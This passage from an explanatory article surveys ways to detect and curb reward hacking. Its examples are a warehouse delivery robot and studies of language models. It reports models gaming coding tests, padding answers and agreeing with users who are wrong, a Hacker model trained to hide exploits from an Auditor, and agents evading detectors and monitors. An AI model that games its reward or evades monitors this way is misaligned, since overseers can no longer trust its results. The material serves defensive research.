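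The designer also has to keep checking for gaming throughout training. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tracked reward and real performance while training a language model on three tasks. When the model learned to game coding tests, its reward rose sharply and its real performance fell below where it had started. When it learned to pad its answers, performance peaked early and then declined as the reward continued to rise. When it learned to agree with users who were wrong, reward and performance rose together for a long time before they separated, so checking only the first part of that run would not have revealed the problem.

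### Automatic detectors

People can't read every log, so researchers have tried to automate the search for gaming. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) analysed 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. The environments included Atari games, simulated walking robots, grid worlds and three tasks built to provoke gaming. They have since revised the paper and retitled it *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*.

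The original version describes six detectors. One compares the reward with a measure of the true objective, and another checks whether the correlation between the two has dropped. The other four look for strange reward patterns, unusual sequences of actions, scores far outside the normal range, and unauthorised access to the code that calculates the reward.

Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and judged that 459 of them (21.3%) involved gaming. The detectors caught about 375 of those (81.7%). They also flagged about 100 episodes that the experts did not consider gaming, so 78.4% of their flags matched the experts' judgment.

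The experts' labels agreed closely, but the labels on the other 13,091 episodes are much weaker. The researchers counted an episode as gaming if at least three of the six detectors flagged it, which they acknowledge is circular. They calculated accuracy only from the expert labels and treated the rest as exploratory, so the evidence for the detectors comes from about a seventh of the total episodes.

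A larger share of alarms would also be false where gaming is rare. The detectors raised about 100 false alarms in 1,697 honest episodes, a rate of 6%. If only 1% of 10,000 episodes involved gaming, the same detectors would catch about 82 of the 100 cases and raise about 600 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eight would be real. METR found gaming in 0.7% of runs in its early tests of o3 on HCAST, so a 1% rate is realistic.

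A bigger limitation is that the two most useful detectors need a measure of the true objective. Shihab and colleagues find that removing either one lowers accuracy more than removing any other detector. A designer who could measure the true objective cheaply in every episode could train on it instead. These detectors make more sense when the measure is too slow or expensive for training, such as a monthly inspection of the shelves.

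Detectors that look for unusual behaviour don't need the true objective, but they can't tell gaming from a good new strategy. They might well have flagged AlphaGo's Move 37. They might also miss a robot that has been parked since the start of training, because parking is normal for that robot.

The study also tested ways of reducing gaming.

| Method | Reduction in gaming | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
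| Behavioural constraints | 28.1% | 5.7% |
| Rebalancing the reward | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| Rewarding several objectives | 41.3% | 6.8% |
| Adversarial training | 47.8% | 8.4% |
| All of them together | 54.6% | 9.1% |

A 54.6% reduction would lower the experts' rate of 21.3% to about 10%, which is still a lot of gaming. Shihab and colleagues expect worse results outside controlled experiments, partly because agents may learn to evade the detectors. But in their three simulated applications, gaming fell from 11.6–18.7% of episodes to 2.9–4.2%, a drop of at least 64%. This seems inconsistent with a maximum of 54.6%, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of what other designers would achieve.

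A separate experiment of 600 training runs is more relevant to conditional rewards. Agents gamed frequent rewards less often than rare ones, by 18.7 percentage points, and a bonus given once at the end of a shift is about as rare as a reward can be. But agents can still game frequent rewards, as in the circling bicycle example. How well the reward matched the true objective made a larger difference, 31.2 points.

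### Learning the reward from human judgement

The designer can have a program learn the reward from people's choices between pairs of behaviours, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, instead of writing a formula for it.

For the delivery robot, two answers from the designer could be enough. If the program assumes that the reward has the form G − p × C, and the designer prefers a brisk shift to both a reckless one and a timid one, the program can narrow p to between 2.5 and about 9.7, the range that gives the right policy.

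This works so well because the program is set up in advance to consider only deliveries and collisions. A reward model trained on video has to learn which features matter. If the preferred robot always moves at a steady, moderate speed, the model might learn to reward that. The robot could then earn a high reward by driving around an empty aisle. A learned reward also can't correct for what people fail to see, as with the gripper that only appeared to grasp its object.

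Another proposal from 2017, inverse reward design by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, keeps the written reward but treats it as evidence of what the designer wanted. Suppose the designer chose goals per collision as the reward after watching only robots that made about 40 deliveries per shift. Among those robots, the ratio sensibly favours fewer collisions, but it doesn't show whether making only two deliveries would be acceptable. A robot using this method would be cautious about any plan that cut deliveries far below 40. This is difficult because the robot needs to know which situations the designer had in mind.

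Learned rewards are now standard for language models. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If this training goes on too long or optimises the score too strongly, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, a problem researchers call over-optimisation.

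Beigi and colleagues show that this still happens with fairly recent open models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a learned reward with no protection against gaming. After training, the model gave in to users who wrongly disagreed with it 67.6% of the time, up from 34.1%. Its average answer on a summarising task grew from 142 tokens to 341.

The researchers then looked at the highest-scoring answers. They found 2 genuine solutions and 303 exploits in the coding task, and 10 genuine answers and 109 exploits in the task that tested for padding. A high score from the reward model was therefore strong evidence of gaming.

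Averaging several reward models helps only partly. It lowered the rate of giving in to users from 67.6% to 49.8%, still well above the starting rate. Reward models trained on the same human choices tend to make the same mistakes, so if one overrates an answer, the others probably will too.

### Staying close to a policy that already works

A proxy reward is most reliable for behaviour close to the base policy, also called the reference policy, so a designer can penalise the agent for moving away from that policy.

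Language-model developers commonly penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new model's choices differ from the original's. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the penalty reduced the rate of giving in to users from 67.6% to 53.8%, but a measure of helpfulness also fell, from 79.2 to 70.1. The penalty applies to all the model's answers, including the good ones.

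Laidlaw and colleagues propose two changes to this penalty. They compare the situations the policies visit as well as the actions they choose, and they replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which penalises rare situations more heavily:

χ² = sum over all states and actions of (new share² / reference share) − 1

Here, a share is the fraction of time a policy spends taking a given action in a given state, discounted if the task uses discounting.

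Suppose the reference driver spends 1% of each shift parked, and the new robot spends half of it parked. If we lump everything else together as driving, χ² is 0.5² / 0.01 + 0.5² / 0.99 − 1, or about 24, and the KL divergence is about 1.6. If the reference driver had parked for only 0.1% of the shift, χ² would be about 249 and the KL divergence only 2.8. The agent then maximises

proxy return − λ × √χ²

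so the second reference driver makes the penalty about three times as large. The square root softens the increase, but it is still steeper than with KL.

The other change matters because small differences in action can add up. Suppose the reference driver turns into a parking bay at 0.01% of junctions and stays there, while the robot does so at 1%. Their choices at any one junction are almost the same, but over 500 junctions the reference driver has a 5% chance of parking and the robot has a 99% chance. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same kind of problem in the diabetes simulator, where giving slightly less insulin each time took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

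The next table compares the usual penalty with the proposed one. It shows median true returns over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
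| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

For the language model, penalising situations is equivalent to penalising actions, so the two penalties differ only in whether they use KL or χ² divergence. Both penalties prevented the disastrous results of training on the proxy alone. The proposed penalty also beat the reference policy in every environment, while the usual penalty made almost no improvement in the pandemic and diabetes simulators.

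These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers tried several values of λ and reported the one with the best true return. A designer with no access to the true reward can't choose λ that way. The theory gives a formula, λ = σ × √(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy and r is its correlation with the true reward. But r is also unknown unless someone can score a sample of behaviour by hand.

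The same theory gives a test for whether a new policy is safe. Its true return is certain to be higher than the reference policy's if

rise in proxy return / σ > √((1 − r²) × χ²)

In the earlier warehouse example, where the correlation is 0.94, a policy that raises the proxy return by one standard deviation passes if its χ² is below about 8.6. The robot that parks for half the shift has a χ² of 24, so it would fail.

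Staying close to a reference policy also limits improvement. In the pandemic simulator, training on the true reward reached −2.65, so the proposed penalty achieved only about a tenth of the possible gain. The method also depends on the quality of the reference policy. If the warehouse used an overly cautious robot as its reference, the penalty would discourage faster driving.

### Putting a cap on the reward

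A simpler way to limit optimisation is to cap the reward so that no single result can dominate training, as CUDA-L1's developers did with their speed-up scores.

A cap would help with the delivery robot's division by zero. When the designer adds 0.01 to the number of collisions, a brisk shift that happens to have no collisions earns 4,000. The table shows the average reward per shift without a cap and with two possible caps.

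| Policy | No cap | Cap of 20 | Cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 181 | 18.3 | 4.7 |
| Brisk | 86 | 11.8 | 5.0 |
| Reckless | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Capping the ratio at 20 stops the lucky shifts from outweighing all the others, but the timid policy still scores highest by a wide margin. A cap of 5 puts the brisk policy slightly ahead of the other two. It also makes the ratio act like a threshold, because a robot with five or more deliveries per collision gains nothing by improving. A robot that made one delivery and parked before hitting anything would earn the maximum reward.

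The threshold bonus is already capped, since it can only be 0 or 1, but that doesn't stop any of its five exploits. Capping a learned reward has a similar weakness. Beigi and colleagues compared 500 genuine answers with 500 exploits, all with high scores. The genuine answers averaged 0.91 and the exploits 0.89, so no cap can separate the two groups.

### Training a second model to look for exploits

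Designers can also search for loopholes before training the model they plan to use. Beigi and colleagues' method, Adversarial Reward Auditing, uses two extra models to do this for learned rewards. The Hacker is a language model trained to get high scores from the reward model. The Auditor is a small network meant to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from genuine answers.

The Auditor can't rely on scores, so it uses the reward model's internal activity. To train it, the researchers need examples of exploits, and they pick them from the Hacker's answers with this formula:

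suspicion = (1 − agreement) × excess

Excess is how far the Hacker's answer outscores the one people preferred, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. Agreement measures whether the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same way as the preferred answer does, based on the reward model's internal activity. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 3 and the Hacker's 7. The excess is (7 − 3) / (3 − 1) = 2. An agreement of 0.2 gives a suspicion of 1.6, but raising the agreement to 0.9 lowers the suspicion to 0.2.

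The two models train against each other. The Hacker gets extra reward for answers that the Auditor thinks are genuine, so it learns to hide its exploits, and the Auditor learns from the ones it missed. When this contest ends, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train the real model on

reward × (Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine)^γ

where γ sets how severe the reduction is. On average, the Auditor gives genuine answers a probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With γ = 2, a genuine answer at that average keeps about 79% of its reward and an exploit keeps about 4%.

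The table compares this with other defences on Llama-3.1-8B. The "retrained reward model" was trained on the Hacker's exploits but has no Auditor.

| Training | Gives in to users | Answer length in tokens | Games coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| No defence | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| Several reward models averaged | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
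| Retrained reward model | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The model also stayed useful, scoring 78.6 for helpfulness, against 79.2 with no defence, and solving slightly more of the coding problems on hidden tests. These results are strong, but they come from the team that invented the method and only from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The model still gamed almost one coding task in five, compared with one in 26 before reinforcement learning.

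The Auditor is much less reliable with unfamiliar exploits. An Auditor trained to spot padding or agreement with users is little better than chance at spotting gamed code. Transfer to or from coding scored between 0.55 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method therefore works best against kinds of gaming the designer has already thought to look for.

The method also needs a learned reward model whose internal activity the designer can inspect. The warehouse's ratio is a formula, so it has no internal activity for the Auditor to inspect. The designer can still use the same idea by training a robot in simulation to raise the ratio while keeping every logged count within its normal range. Any behavior the robot learns this way exploits a loophole in both the reward and the log.

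Multiplying a suspected exploit's reward by a small fraction could create a new loophole if rewards can be negative. A bad shift under a linear penalty might earn −20. If an auditor decided that the shift was probably an exploit and multiplied its reward by 0.05, the robot would get −1, so looking suspicious would raise its reward.

### Comparing the methods

None of these studies tested the delivery robot's exploits, so the third column is an inference from how each method works.

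| Method | What it needs | Threshold and ratio exploits it would catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate counts | Measurements that the reward doesn't use | Parking, coasting, skipped trips, padding and hidden collisions; gambling if the log is detailed enough | Extra sensors and someone to read the logs |
| Automatic detectors | Labelled examples and usually a measure of the true objective | Those that greatly reduce deliveries | False alarms, especially when gaming is rare |
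| Learned reward | People's judgements of many different shifts | Parking, coasting and skipped trips, if people have seen examples | People's time, and new loopholes in the learned reward |
| Staying close to a reference policy | A policy that already works fairly well | Parking, skipped trips and padding, if the reference policy rarely does them | Lost improvements |
| Capped reward | A sensible cap | Huge rewards from dividing by almost zero | Coasting above the cap |
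| Adversarial Reward Auditing | A learned reward model open to inspection | None while the reward is a formula | Training two more models |

Separate counts are the obvious method to start with in a warehouse. They take little effort, catch most of the exploits, and provide information that several of the other methods also require.

### When a detector becomes part of the reward

If a designer uses a detector in training, for example by taking away the reward from any shift it flags, the detector becomes part of the reward and the agent can game it too. Suppose the robot's reward is its ratio and the detector flags any shift with fewer than 20 deliveries. The robot will learn to make its 20 safest deliveries and then park. The detector will stop flagging its shifts, even though half the parcels are still on the shelves.

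Beigi and colleagues reward a language model, the Hacker, for this kind of evasion, and it learns to do it. They freeze the Auditor before training the real model because they expect ordinary training to put less pressure on it than the Hacker did. That may be true for the length of their experiments, but a frozen detector can't adapt if the model learns to evade it during longer training.

It is safer to leave the detector out of the reward and use it only to decide when a person should investigate. Even then, designers who discard every flagged training run and try again until one passes can select for gaming that the detector misses. Suppose the detector misses 18% of gaming runs and wrongly flags 6% of honest ones. If half of all runs involve gaming, about 16% of the runs that pass will involve gaming. If nine in ten runs involve gaming, about 63% of those that pass will too. When a detector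 flags most runs, the designer should fix the reward instead of waiting for a run that passes.

A measure can also become less reliable even if it is never used in training. The forum post *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, from Aether Research, reports preliminary experiments in which training a language model against one monitor sometimes weakened a separate deception detector that read the model's internal activity. The warehouse should therefore test its spare measures periodically, for instance by staging a few collisions and checking that the inspectors find the damage.
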